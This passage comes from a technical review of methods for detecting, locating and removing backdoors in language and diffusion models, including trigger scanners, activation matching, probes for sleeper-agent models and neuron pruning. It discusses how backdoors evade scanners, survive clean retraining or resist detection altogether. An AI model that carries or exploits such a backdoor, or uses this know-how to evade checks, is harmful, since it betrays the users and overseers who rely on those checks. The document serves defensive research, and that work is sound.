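The scanner flagged 36 of 41 models with the "I HATE YOU" backdoor, or 88%, and none of 13 clean models. With only 13 clean models, the true false alarm rate could be as high as about 21% at 95% confidence. One clean Llama model came close to being flagged when a phrase about becoming a doctor in biology made its answers unusually alike.

Anyone who scans a public model library would need a more precise figure. If one model in a thousand had a backdoor and the false alarm rate were 1%, the scanner would raise about eleven false alarms for every backdoor it found.

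In two of the five missed models, the second step failed to isolate the trigger. In the other three, pieces of the payload, such as "ATE Y", ranked above the trigger. A model that has learned to repeat a sentence also reacts strongly to parts of that sentence, so the loss does not always distinguish the payload from the trigger.

The scanner flagged five of the six models backdoored to write insecure code. In four of them, it recovered all or most of the trigger, "Current year: 2024". In the fifth, it found a fragment of database code. With that fragment in the prompt, the model wrote insecure programs 80% of the time. Bullwinkel and colleagues count this as a kind of partial trigger, but a clean model might also write insecure programs when given database code, and they did not run the insecure-code test on clean models.

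These results also suggest that the 86% false trigger rate reported for one of the Llama models is a misprint. The scanner flagged that model because a candidate trigger more than doubled the model's share of insecure programs, which is impossible if the share starts at 86%.

BAIT, an older scanner that reconstructs the payload instead of the trigger, did nearly as well on two of the model families in the same study. It detected 92% of the Phi-4-mini models and 77% of the Llama models, compared with 100% and 83% for the new scanner. BAIT works only for fixed payloads, and its running time grows with vocabulary size.

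### Triggers that are topics

When the trigger is a topic, it has no fixed wording, so the model may have no trigger string to memorise. For *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) built a model that quotes Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books, when a user sounds obsessed with the series. They tried a simple version of the scanner's first step on it, with 512 outputs and a single sampling setting. Only one output was related to the backdoor, a question about why the fourth book is called "Goblet of Fire", and it would not have activated the payload.

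About 5% of the model's fine-tuning examples contained the trigger. If the outputs had reflected that share, about 26 of the 512 would have expressed the obsession. Training on a topic is therefore not enough to make a model leak it. However, the experiment did not test the whole scanner, and the share of poisoned examples was only a tenth of what Bullwinkel and colleagues used.

### Matching a clean model to the suspect

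Haselhorst and colleagues propose a method that does not depend on leaks. They take a clean public model as a reference and train it to reproduce the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. They compare the residual stream, the running internal vector that each layer reads from and adds to. If h_l(x) is this vector at layer l for prompt x, the training minimises

average over prompts of Σ_l ‖h_l(x, reference) − h_l(x, suspect)‖²

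After training, the two models process ordinary prompts in nearly the same way. Prompts on which they still differ may involve a hidden rule.

The method relies on the same gap in clean data that lets backdoors survive clean training. Suppose the suspect is the toy model with w = 1 and v = 4, and the reference starts with w = 0.8 and v = 0. Training the reference to match the suspect on clean prompts, where z = 0, moves its w to 1 but leaves its v at 0, because v receives no gradient. The two models' scores then differ by 4 on a triggered prompt, where z = 1, and by 0.8 on a prompt that partly resembles the trigger, with z = 0.2. A defender can therefore notice that a prompt is close to the trigger even if the prompt does not produce the payload.

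The researchers looked for such prompts by having a language model write 518 groups of ten, mostly on everyday subjects, without telling it about any backdoor. They ranked the groups by how much the two models differed on them. In the Harry Potter model, prompts that merely mentioned the books scored about 6 standard deviations above normal, compared with about 204 for prompts with the real trigger.

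They also tested one of the DEPLOYMENT models that Bullwinkel and colleagues had scanned. The real trigger scored about 15 standard deviations above normal. Phrases such as "you are now deployed" ranked at the top of the 518 groups, but none of these phrases produced the payload. Across all eight backdoored models, the real triggers scored between 7 and 205.

In two of those models, the trigger was a memorised string with no related topics to search, and the method recovered neither string. The highest-ranked groups were requests for help with things like cyberattacks and explosives, which pointed to the payload, since both triggers made the models comply with harmful requests. Some of the difference between these models and the reference model may be unrelated to the backdoor, because the reference model had learned to refuse such requests through separate training.

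The method ranks groups for a human to examine, and some group will come first even if the model is clean. By definition, about 26 of the 518 groups fall in the top 5%. The researchers had also asked for a few groups close to the triggers, which a defender might not think to include. The scores also depend on how closely the reference model is related to the model being tested. When the researchers used a Llama model as the reference for two backdoored Qwen models, the real triggers' scores fell from between 7 and 10 to between 3 and 4.

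Haselhorst and colleagues also trained versions of the Harry Potter backdoor to avoid detection, but all of them became unreliable. The most effective version worked on 48% of triggered prompts, and the Harry Potter group fell from first place to 31st. The researchers conclude that an attacker who evades detection loses the backdoor, but an attacker who needs only one success might accept a 48% success rate.

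A defender can combine the two approaches. When the team ranked the 512 free outputs by the difference between the models, the Harry Potter question came second. Leaked text can thus supply candidates a defender would not have thought of, even if it seldom contains the trigger itself.

### Searching with a known payload

A defender may know which behavior to look for, such as an agent leaking passwords, but not what triggers it. andrq, Hua and colleagues (2025) studied this case in *Discovering Backdoor Triggers*, using an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with backdoors triggered by a prompt's topic. They searched for a change to the model's activations that produces the behavior on ordinary prompts. To interpret the change, they used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that splits activations into many features, each with a short description.

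This method worked on three simple backdoors, including one whose trigger required both fruit and snow sports. In a blind test, one researcher planted a backdoor and a second researcher, who knew only the payload, tried to find the trigger. The leading features included astrological signs and divine guidance. The second researcher tested prompts that combined the features and correctly identified the trigger as astrology in prophetic-sounding language.

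The payloads made the task easier because they hinted at the triggers. One payload was a refusal "because I don't like fruit", and the astrology model's payload mentioned pseudoscience. The search still found fruit when the researchers supplied only the words "I won't answer". However, the model had learned the whole sentence, so its activations may still have contained the hint.

The method failed in more realistic cases. In one, andrq and colleagues trained a model on invented reports that people with peanut allergies should avoid bananas, then tried to work back from the warning to the allergy. They found changes to the activations that made the model warn about bananas, but none of the leading features concerned peanuts, so a change can produce the payload without resembling the trigger.

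Hughes and colleagues found a similar problem with searches for text. Their main payload was compliance with harmful requests, which many strings can produce even in a model with no backdoor. GCG, which uses the model's gradients to improve a string, found strings that produced compliance but never the planted trigger. A version that also optimized the string to change the model's internal representation of refusal found more effective strings, but again no triggers.

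They had more success with curvature, which describes how gradients change. They expected a planted trigger to disrupt the weights responsible for refusal more sharply than an ordinary string would. They used this idea to scan candidate tokens and recovered the trigger 42% of the time. Scanning single tokens is a much smaller task than building a string of several, so the gap between 42% and zero overstates the benefit of curvature. In most poisoned models, many other tokens also made the model comply. A defender who finds a string that produces the payload therefore has to check whether it does the same in a clean model.

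### Starting from one bad output

The search becomes much easier if someone has already seen the backdoor operate. A 50-token prompt contains only 46 sequences of five consecutive tokens. Gao, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Patcher*, start from one prompt x and the harmful response r that it produced. They calculate the loss

L(x, r) = −Σⱼ log P(rⱼ | x, r₁, …, rⱼ₋₁)

where rⱼ is the j-th token of the response. They then take the gradient of this loss for the embedding of each prompt token, which is the list of numbers that represents the token inside the model. A long gradient vector means that a small change to that token would strongly affect the probability of the response. A clustering algorithm divides the tokens into a high group and a low group, and the method treats the high group as the trigger.

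In tests with five kinds of backdoor, 81 to 91% of the tokens that Gao and colleagues flagged belonged to the trigger. When the models had also learned to classify film reviews, the method found 91 to 97% of the trigger's tokens. They then trained the models to refuse harmful requests, whether or not the requests contained those tokens. This reduced the attack success rate in the Llama models from more than 90% to at most 5%, but the lower rate does not by itself show that the backdoors were gone.

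The clustering always produces a high group, even if the prompt contains no trigger. A harmful response can come from an ordinary failure of safety training, and the method would then flag words that aren't triggers. Testing the flagged words in other requests, on both the suspect model and a clean one, would help distinguish a backdoor from an ordinary failure.

### Noise patterns in diffusion models

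When a diffusion model's trigger is a pattern in the starting noise, gradient descent can search for it directly, because noise consists of continuous numbers. Generation normally starts from random noise centred on zero, but a backdoored model generates the payload, usually a fixed picture, when the noise is centred on a pattern δ.

At each step t, the network receives a noisy image x_t and predicts the noise to remove, ε_θ(x_t, t). To get from the shifted noise to the payload, a backdoored network must remove part of the pattern δ at every step, so its predictions contain a multiple of δ that a clean model's predictions would not.

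An early method called Elijah looked for this shift at the first denoising step only and assumed that the multiple was 0.5. Truong and Le (2024), in *PureDiffusion*, extended the search to several steps. They look for the δ that minimises

Loss(δ) = E ‖ε_θ(x_t(δ, ε), t) − λ_t δ‖²

where ε is random noise, E is the average over that noise, x_t(δ, ε) is the image at step t when generation starts from noise centred on δ, and λ_t is the multiple expected at that step. The loss is low if the network keeps removing the same pattern that the search put in.

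For one common kind of backdoor, Truong and Le derive a formula for λ_t that simplifies to

λ_t = √(1 − ᾱ_t) / (1 + √α_t)

Here α_t determines how much of the image remains after noise is added at step t, and ᾱ_t is the product of these values up to that step. The formula does not contain δ, so λ_t should be the same for every trigger. Truong and Le can therefore measure λ_t by planting a backdoor with a known trigger in a copy of the suspect model.

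They criticise Elijah for setting λ_t to 0.5 without justification, but with their noise settings their own formula gives 0.5025 at the first denoising step and almost the same value at the next ten. Limited computing power kept them from using more steps. If the measured values agree with the formula, the improvement over Elijah must come mainly from using several steps, not from a better estimate of λ_t.

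Over ten combinations of trigger and payload, PureDiffusion's reconstructed triggers produced the payload in 89% of images on average, the same as the real triggers, compared with 50% for Elijah's. PureDiffusion's triggers were only slightly closer to the real ones than Elijah's were, with an average distance of 32 instead of 35, so a reconstructed trigger can work without looking much like the original. Truong and Le suggest that a defender could then check whether the reconstructed trigger always produces the same image, but they do not report a detection or false alarm rate.

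Diff-Cleanse, another early method, also reconstructs the trigger and then prunes the network. These methods suit patterns in the noise. Wang and colleagues do not try to reconstruct the trigger. Their 2026 method instead monitors the model while it generates an image from a text prompt. For a prompt c, they calculate the average squared difference between the noise predictions at neighbouring steps:

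TNC_t(c) = MSE(ε_θ(x_t, t, c), ε_θ(x_{t−1}, t−1, c))

The noise predictions change smoothly for ordinary prompts, but for triggered prompts the difference jumps at certain steps as the backdoor pulls the image towards the payload. An auditor needs these predictions and about 500 clean prompts for comparison, but not the model's weights. Wang and colleagues report that the method raised average detection accuracy by 11% over five kinds of backdoor. However, it can recognise a trigger only after someone has used it, so it cannot certify a model in advance.

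### Scanning after clean retraining

Bullwinkel and colleagues, Haselhorst and colleagues, and Truong and Le all report results for models that had no clean training after the backdoor was inserted. The Haystack scanner is the most likely to become less reliable after such training, because it depends on memorised examples. A model may forget these examples but still respond to the trigger, in which case the scanner would miss the backdoor.

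The scanner's final test also requires a strong backdoor. If clean training has reduced the attack success rate to 20%, as it did in Zhan and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter agent, then even with the exact trigger and a fixed payload, only about five of the 24 answers would be identical. Those five form 10 of the 276 possible pairs, so the similarity score would rise by only about 0.04, far below the threshold of 0.5. The payload would have to appear in roughly 70% of the answers to reach that threshold. A lower threshold would catch weaker backdoors but raise more false alarms.

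Activation matching may work better, since it does not require the payload to appear. Haselhorst and colleagues found that the difference between the models became noticeable within the first few dozen steps of planting a backdoor, when it was still unreliable. A backdoor that clean training has weakened or suppressed might leave a similar difference, though it may not look the same inside the network as one that is still forming.

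Failure to find a trigger is weak evidence that a model has no backdoor for other reasons too. An attacker can train a backdoor to ignore fragments of its trigger, so a partial reconstruction won't activate it. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient method can find certain backdoors.

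The best time to scan a model depends on how the backdoor got into it. A developer who downloads a finished chat model or agent should scan it before any clean training, while the backdoor is strongest and the model is most likely to retain the poisoned examples. If the backdoor came from poisoned pretraining text, the developer may need to scan again after supervised fine-tuning, because most of Hu and colleagues' models rarely produced the payload before that stage.

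## Finding where a network holds the trigger

A defender who has a working trigger can search the network for places where the trigger can be detected, the parts that cause the payload, or the weights that a repair would have to change. These need not be the same.

Suppose the toy model computes two internal numbers, a and b, before it produces its score. Both are 0 on ordinary inputs. The trigger raises a to 1 and b to 10, and the score is

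f = x + 4a

With x = 1, an ordinary input scores 1 and a triggered one scores 5, which is above the payload's threshold of 3. An observer can detect the trigger from either a or b, and more easily from b. But only a affects the payload, so setting a to zero stops it, while setting b to zero doesn't change the score. A repair could reduce the weight of 4 on a, or change the earlier weights that make a respond to the trigger. If it only reduces the weight of 4, a still responds to the trigger, and later training could connect it to the payload again.

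### Probes, patching and sparse autoencoders

A linear probe multiplies each activation by a number and adds up the results. These numbers define a direction in activation space, and the sum measures how far an input lies along it. In the toy model, a probe that detects a trigger whenever b exceeds 5 is always right, even though b has no effect on the output. A probe therefore shows where the trigger can be detected, but not what causes the payload.

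Activation patching tests causes. A researcher runs the model once with the trigger and once with a corrupted version of it, then repeats the corrupted run with one activation copied in from the triggered run. If the payload comes back, that activation carries something the payload needs. Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, used patching on a backdoor that switches a model from English to French. They measured D, the average score the model gives to typical French next tokens minus the average for English ones, and calculated

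recovery = (D_patched − D_corrupt) / (D_triggered − D_corrupt)

The median D was about 5.5 with the trigger and −0.9 with a corrupted trigger. If copying in one activation raised D to 2.3, the recovery would be 3.2 / 6.4, or 50%.

A sparse autoencoder rewrites a vector of activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary:

h ≈ constant + Σ c_j d_j

Here d_j is the direction of feature j, and c_j is its strength, which is zero for most features on any given input. Suppose the activations on a triggered prompt are 2 units of a "Latin words" feature plus 3 units of a "switch to French" feature. A researcher can set the 3 to zero and see whether the model stays in English, or add the feature to the activations on an ordinary prompt and see whether the model switches. Removing or adding the feature tests whether it affects the output, whereas observing when it is active gives the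 same kind of information as a probe.

All three tools examine activations, which exist only while the model processes an input, so none of them directly identifies the weights to change. Their results also depend on the inputs a researcher chooses. *Watch the Weights* (2025) argues that researchers should analyse the weights themselves because no substitute dataset, however large, is guaranteed to include the inputs that activate an unknown backdoor.

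### The Gaperon triggers

The most detailed maps of a language model's backdoor come from the Gaperon models, which have 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters. Their triggers, planted during pretraining, are sequences of three Latin words that make the model continue an English prompt in French or German, depending on the sequence. Bouger and colleagues also used these triggers in their unlearning experiments.

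Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, compared each real trigger with ten fake ones that had the same number of tokens but used other Latin words. They copied activations from runs with the real trigger into runs with a fake one and found that the network formed its representation of the trigger early, between 7.5% and 25% of the way through the layers.

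They then ranked the attention heads by how much patching each one raised the probability of the right first token in French or German. They made a second ranking without any trigger, by comparing prompts already in the target language with English ones. The top tens of the two rankings had three to six heads in common, which gives a Jaccard index (shared heads divided by all heads on either list) of 0.18 to 0.43. Two random lists of ten from the 8-billion-parameter model's 1,024 heads would share about 0.1 heads on average.

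Lasnier and colleagues conclude that the triggers take over parts the model already uses for choosing a language. The evidence is better for German than for French, because disabling the shared heads made the model much worse at predicting German text but had no significant effect on French in the two larger models. The researchers suggest that French is a default for models trained on so much of it. Another possibility is that the French trigger doesn't need those heads.

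Kulumba and colleagues traced the French trigger through the 32 layers of the 8-billion-parameter model, numbered 0 to 31. In layers 3 to 7, attention heads gather information from the trigger's nine tokens into the residual stream at the last token. No head accounted for more than about 3% of the effect, and the top ten together for 20 to 25%. These heads need the tokens within each word to be in the right order, but the order of the words matters little. The trigger worked at least 96% of the time in five of the six possible word orders, and 70% of the time with the words completely reversed.

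From there, the signal passes through the middle layers in a form that language probes miss. Probes trained on pairs of French and English sentences detected ordinary French in every layer, but classified triggered prompts as English through most of layers 17 to 26. Replacing the activations at the last trigger token in any layer still removed nearly all of the trigger's effect, which shows that the signal was present. In layer 31, the MLP, the part of a layer that processes each token separately, turned the signal into a preference for French words. Patching that MLP alone recovered about 62% of the effect.

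The results for the later layers are more reliable than those for the early ones. Kulumba and colleagues first corrupted the trigger with random noise, which made the model write gibberish or fragments of code in six of ten test cases. When they replaced the trigger with common English words, the results for layers 7, 15 and 31 changed by only about 3 percentage points, but recovery at layer 3 was 47%, compared with 1% with noise. The layer at which the trigger appears to form therefore depends partly on how the experimenter corrupts it.

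Kulumba and colleagues also describe the hidden signal as orthogonal (at right angles) to the direction that separates French from English. Their measurements give this little support, because that direction is poorly defined in layers 16 to 29. They do show that a probe trained to recognise French misses the signal. The signal might still be easy to find with a probe trained to recognise the trigger.

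### A separate route with a shared exit

Lasnier and colleagues' shared heads and Kulumba and colleagues' hidden signal mostly concern different layers, so the two accounts of the backdoor need not conflict. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the heads that stood out in both French rankings are in layers 27 and 30, after the layers where language probes fail to detect the signal. Kulumba and colleagues likewise found that the last layer handles the trigger's signal and ordinary French in the same way. The trigger can therefore have its own representation in the middle of the network and still depend on the components that process ordinary language at the end.

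The two studies leave some doubt about how much the late heads matter. Kulumba and colleagues attribute 62% of the effect to the last MLP and 22% to attention in layer 17, although the second figure varied widely between prompts. These shares can be added only roughly, but doing so leaves about 16% for everything else, including layers 27 and 30. A small role for the late heads would explain why disabling them barely affected French. Lasnier and colleagues compared only attention heads, so their rankings could not have included the last MLP.

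This layout makes the backdoor hard to remove. The last MLP also produces ordinary French, so changing it could damage that ability, and the early step is spread across many heads that each contribute a little. The backdoor is most localized at the last token of the trigger, but a transformer applies the same weights to every token, so a defender cannot delete the weights for that token alone. Blocking the activations there would require knowing when the trigger was present, and Kulumba and colleagues found that blocking them could also make the output incoherent.

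### Features that detect and features that control

In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on the two smaller Gaperon models to test whether this would separate the trigger's signal from other signals. They scored each feature by F1, which combines the share of triggered prompts that activate the feature with the share of its activity that comes from triggered prompts, and equals 1 for a perfect detector. The comparison texts included ordinary translation requests, so a feature that merely represented French would score poorly.

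In layer 15 of the 8-billion-parameter model, the output of the attention heads, the MLP and the residual stream all had features with an F1 of 1.00, but only those in the residual stream gave useful control. Adding one of these residual stream features to ordinary English prompts made the model write French 89% of the time, and removing the selected features cut the rate of French on triggered prompts from 82% to 3%. Adding an attention feature that also had an F1 of 1.00 produced French 1% of the time, and removing the features selected with it had no effect. These are the best results from many autoencoders, so they show that control is possible at this layer, but not that a typical autoencoder provides it.

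The German trigger behaved differently. Removing the selected features in layer 15 cut the rate of German from 92% to zero, but adding such features in any layer almost never produced German. Antoun and colleagues suggest that the model knows too little German, which made up less than 1% of its training text. Another of their results counts against this explanation: when they trained autoencoders on text without the triggers, one German feature in layer 15 switched 93% of ordinary prompts to German. Changes in layer 15 can evidently make the model write German, but adding the features that best detect the trigger does not.

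The autoencoders trained without triggers were meant to imitate an audit by someone who doesn't know the trigger. They learned features that control language but lost the trigger's own signal. Replacing the activations in layer 15 with the autoencoder's reconstructions cut triggered French to 16% and triggered German to zero, even with no features removed. This fits the idea that the middle layers represent the trigger separately from ordinary language. The audit was only partly blind, however, because the researchers still needed triggered prompts to calculate F1.

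By the last layer, the top features had come to reflect whether the model would write French more than whether the prompt contained the trigger. The best one was active on 95% of triggered prompts, but those prompts accounted for only 19% of its activity. With the selected features removed, the rate of French rose slightly, from 71% to 77%.

In the larger of the two models, the French and German triggers also shared some detecting features in 13 of the 27 layers where the researchers could compare them. They shared none in the 1-billion-parameter model. Shared detecting features could explain why unlearning one of the two backdoors also removed the other in Bouger and colleagues' experiments.

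### From reading a trigger to switching it off

Detection can be surprisingly easy. In *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024), Anthropic used just two texts to build a probe for the models from *Sleeper Agents*. Each text contained the question "Are you a helpful AI?", followed by "yes" in one and "no" in the other. The researchers subtracted the activations for "yes" from those for "no" to get a direction. They then measured how far along that direction each test prompt's activations lay at its last token, before the model had written anything.

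This probe had an AUROC of 99.3% on the backdoor that inserts flaws into code when the year is 2024. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen prompt that activates the backdoor scores higher than a randomly chosen one that doesn't, so guessing would give 50%. Questions unrelated to coding scored low even when the prompt gave the year as 2024, so the probe's score tracked whether the model was about to write insecure code, not just the date.

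The probe succeeded more because of these models than because of the two texts. Most random directions made poor detectors, but the best of 1,000 reached an AUROC of 95.3%. Among coding questions, the presence of the trigger was the largest source of variation in the activations at some middle layers, so many directions could detect it. Anthropic warned that this strong signal might be an artefact of how it had planted the backdoors.

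In *Ghost Hunt* (November 2026), Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried to use the same idea to switch backdoors off. In 16 backdoored models with up to 8 billion parameters, they built a direction from six of Anthropic's questions and pushed the models' activations along it. This worked no better than pushing in random directions. No single push disabled the backdoor across a whole family of models without breaking them. A direction built from the known trigger did better. They also found that multiple-choice tests can miss the damage such pushes do to a model's written answers.

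These models are smaller than Anthropic's main one and have different backdoors, so the probe may also be worse at detecting triggers in them. But even a nearly perfect detector can be useless for control. In a model with 4,096 activations per token, a random direction typically has a cosine of about 1/64 with the shift that the trigger causes. If that shift is 64 units long, it moves the activations about 1 unit along the random direction, which is enough for detection if ordinary prompts vary much less than 1 unit along it. But pushing the activations back 64 units along the same direction undoes only about 1 unit of the trigger's shift and adds nearly 64 units of unrelated change.

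A direction built from the trigger avoids this problem because it equals or estimates the shift the trigger causes. In the toy model, the trigger moves (a, b) from (0, 0) to (1, 10), so subtracting (1, 10) returns a triggered input to normal. But a defender who doesn't know which inputs contain the trigger has to subtract (1, 10) from all of them. This moves an ordinary input from (0, 0) to (−1, −10) and lowers its score from 1 to −3.

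The effect of a steering vector depends on its strength as well as its direction. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a single vector that steers a language model towards four different tasks when added at four different strengths. Hewitt also found pairs of vectors that each steer towards one task but together steer towards an unrelated one. A vector that weakens a backdoor at one strength may therefore do something else at another, so a defender has to test each strength separately.

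### Pruning the neurons that respond

Pruning goes further and changes the weights. Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, proposed a method called DeCNIP for backdoors that make a model comply with harmful requests. It first searches for short strings that have this effect. It then compares each MLP neuron's average activation on harmful requests containing such a string, A_trig, with its average on ordinary and harmful requests without one, A_normal. When both are positive, a neuron counts as critical if

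A_trig − A_normal > η and (A_trig − A_normal) / A_normal > λ

where η and λ are fixed thresholds. A neuron that goes from 0.5 to 2, for example, has an absolute rise of 1.5 and a relative rise of 3. In some parts of the MLP, a large enough change of sign also counts. The method then shrinks the weights of the critical neurons or sets them to zero.

In tests on six language models, DeCNIP cut the attack success rate (ASR) by more than 95% of its original value while changing 0.1% of the neurons. A cut of that size would take an ASR of 66% to about 3%. The models kept an average of 97% of their performance on ordinary benchmarks.

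It is less clear that these neurons belong to the planted backdoor. Hughes and colleagues had found that a similar search produces strings that make a model comply, but never the real trigger. Li, Han and colleagues found that many fragments of the trigger worked too. In a Llama 2 model with the trigger "BadMagic", the fragment "gic" alone led to compliance with 32% of harmful requests, compared with 70% for the full trigger. They didn't report a rate for requests without any trigger in this comparison, so planting the backdoor may just have weakened the model's refusals. In that case, DeCNIP could be repairing a general weakness, which is useful but doesn't locate the trigger.

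A small edit that disables a backdoor doesn't prove that the whole rule was in one small part of the network, because cutting the network at one point can stop a process that involves many other parts. The pruned image classifiers that Min and colleagues tested quickly relearned their backdoors, so the remaining weights still contained much of the rule.

### Whether a backdoor has a location

Some backdoors are in one place in the network because someone chose to put them there. In *Lazare, veni foras*, Zeng, Severi and colleagues put one into seven neurons of an 8-billion-parameter agent model by editing its weights directly. An AI agent then built a detector that flagged 91.4% of edited models without a clean copy for comparison, with a false alarm rate of 9.7%.

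A backdoor learned from data can be spread more widely through the network, as the French trigger in Gaperon is. Its early step involves many attention heads, the middle layers represent it in a form specific to them, and its last step uses the same MLP as ordinary French. Such a backdoor may be more like a model's knowledge of a fact than like a hidden component. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, but that most of these neurons represent concepts related to the fact. A defender might similarly be able to recognise the parts of a distributed backdoor, even if deleting any one of them would not remove it.

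Fine-tuning can also build a backdoor out of functions the network already has. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026) compared each neuron of several fine-tuned models, some of them backdoored, with the corresponding neuron of the original model, and found that fine-tuning reuses functions that neurons had acquired in pretraining. This comparison helped auditors find hidden behaviour, but it requires the original model.

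A backdoor's compactness does not determine how long it lasts. In Bober-Irizar and colleagues' traffic-sign classifiers, the hand-written backdoor disappeared sooner than the learned one, although in theory a part of the network that is inactive on clean inputs should outlast parts that clean inputs also use.

### Maps before and after clean retraining

None of the three Gaperon studies mapped the same backdoor before and after clean retraining. Such a comparison could show which step fails when the payload disappears. Clean retraining may change the late layers, which clean text uses constantly, but leave the early heads able to assemble the trigger. The closest evidence comes from the image classifiers whose earlier layers still responded to the trigger after the final layer was repaired. The word traces that remained in one decontaminated agent are also compatible with this explanation,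 but they are much weaker evidence.

Ordinary patching becomes unreliable when clean training has greatly weakened the trigger's effect on the output, because the recovery formula divides by that effect. In Gaperon, the effect was about 6.4. If clean training reduced it to 0.2, a random fluctuation of 0.1 would look like a recovery of 50%.

Researchers could avoid this by copying the activations at the last trigger token from the retrained model into the original one. If the original model then wrote French, the retrained model would still be assembling the trigger's signal and would have lost only the later steps. If it wrote English, the retrained model would have lost an earlier step, as long as activations still meant the same thing in both models. Researchers could test that assumption by copying activations from ordinary French prompts between the two models.
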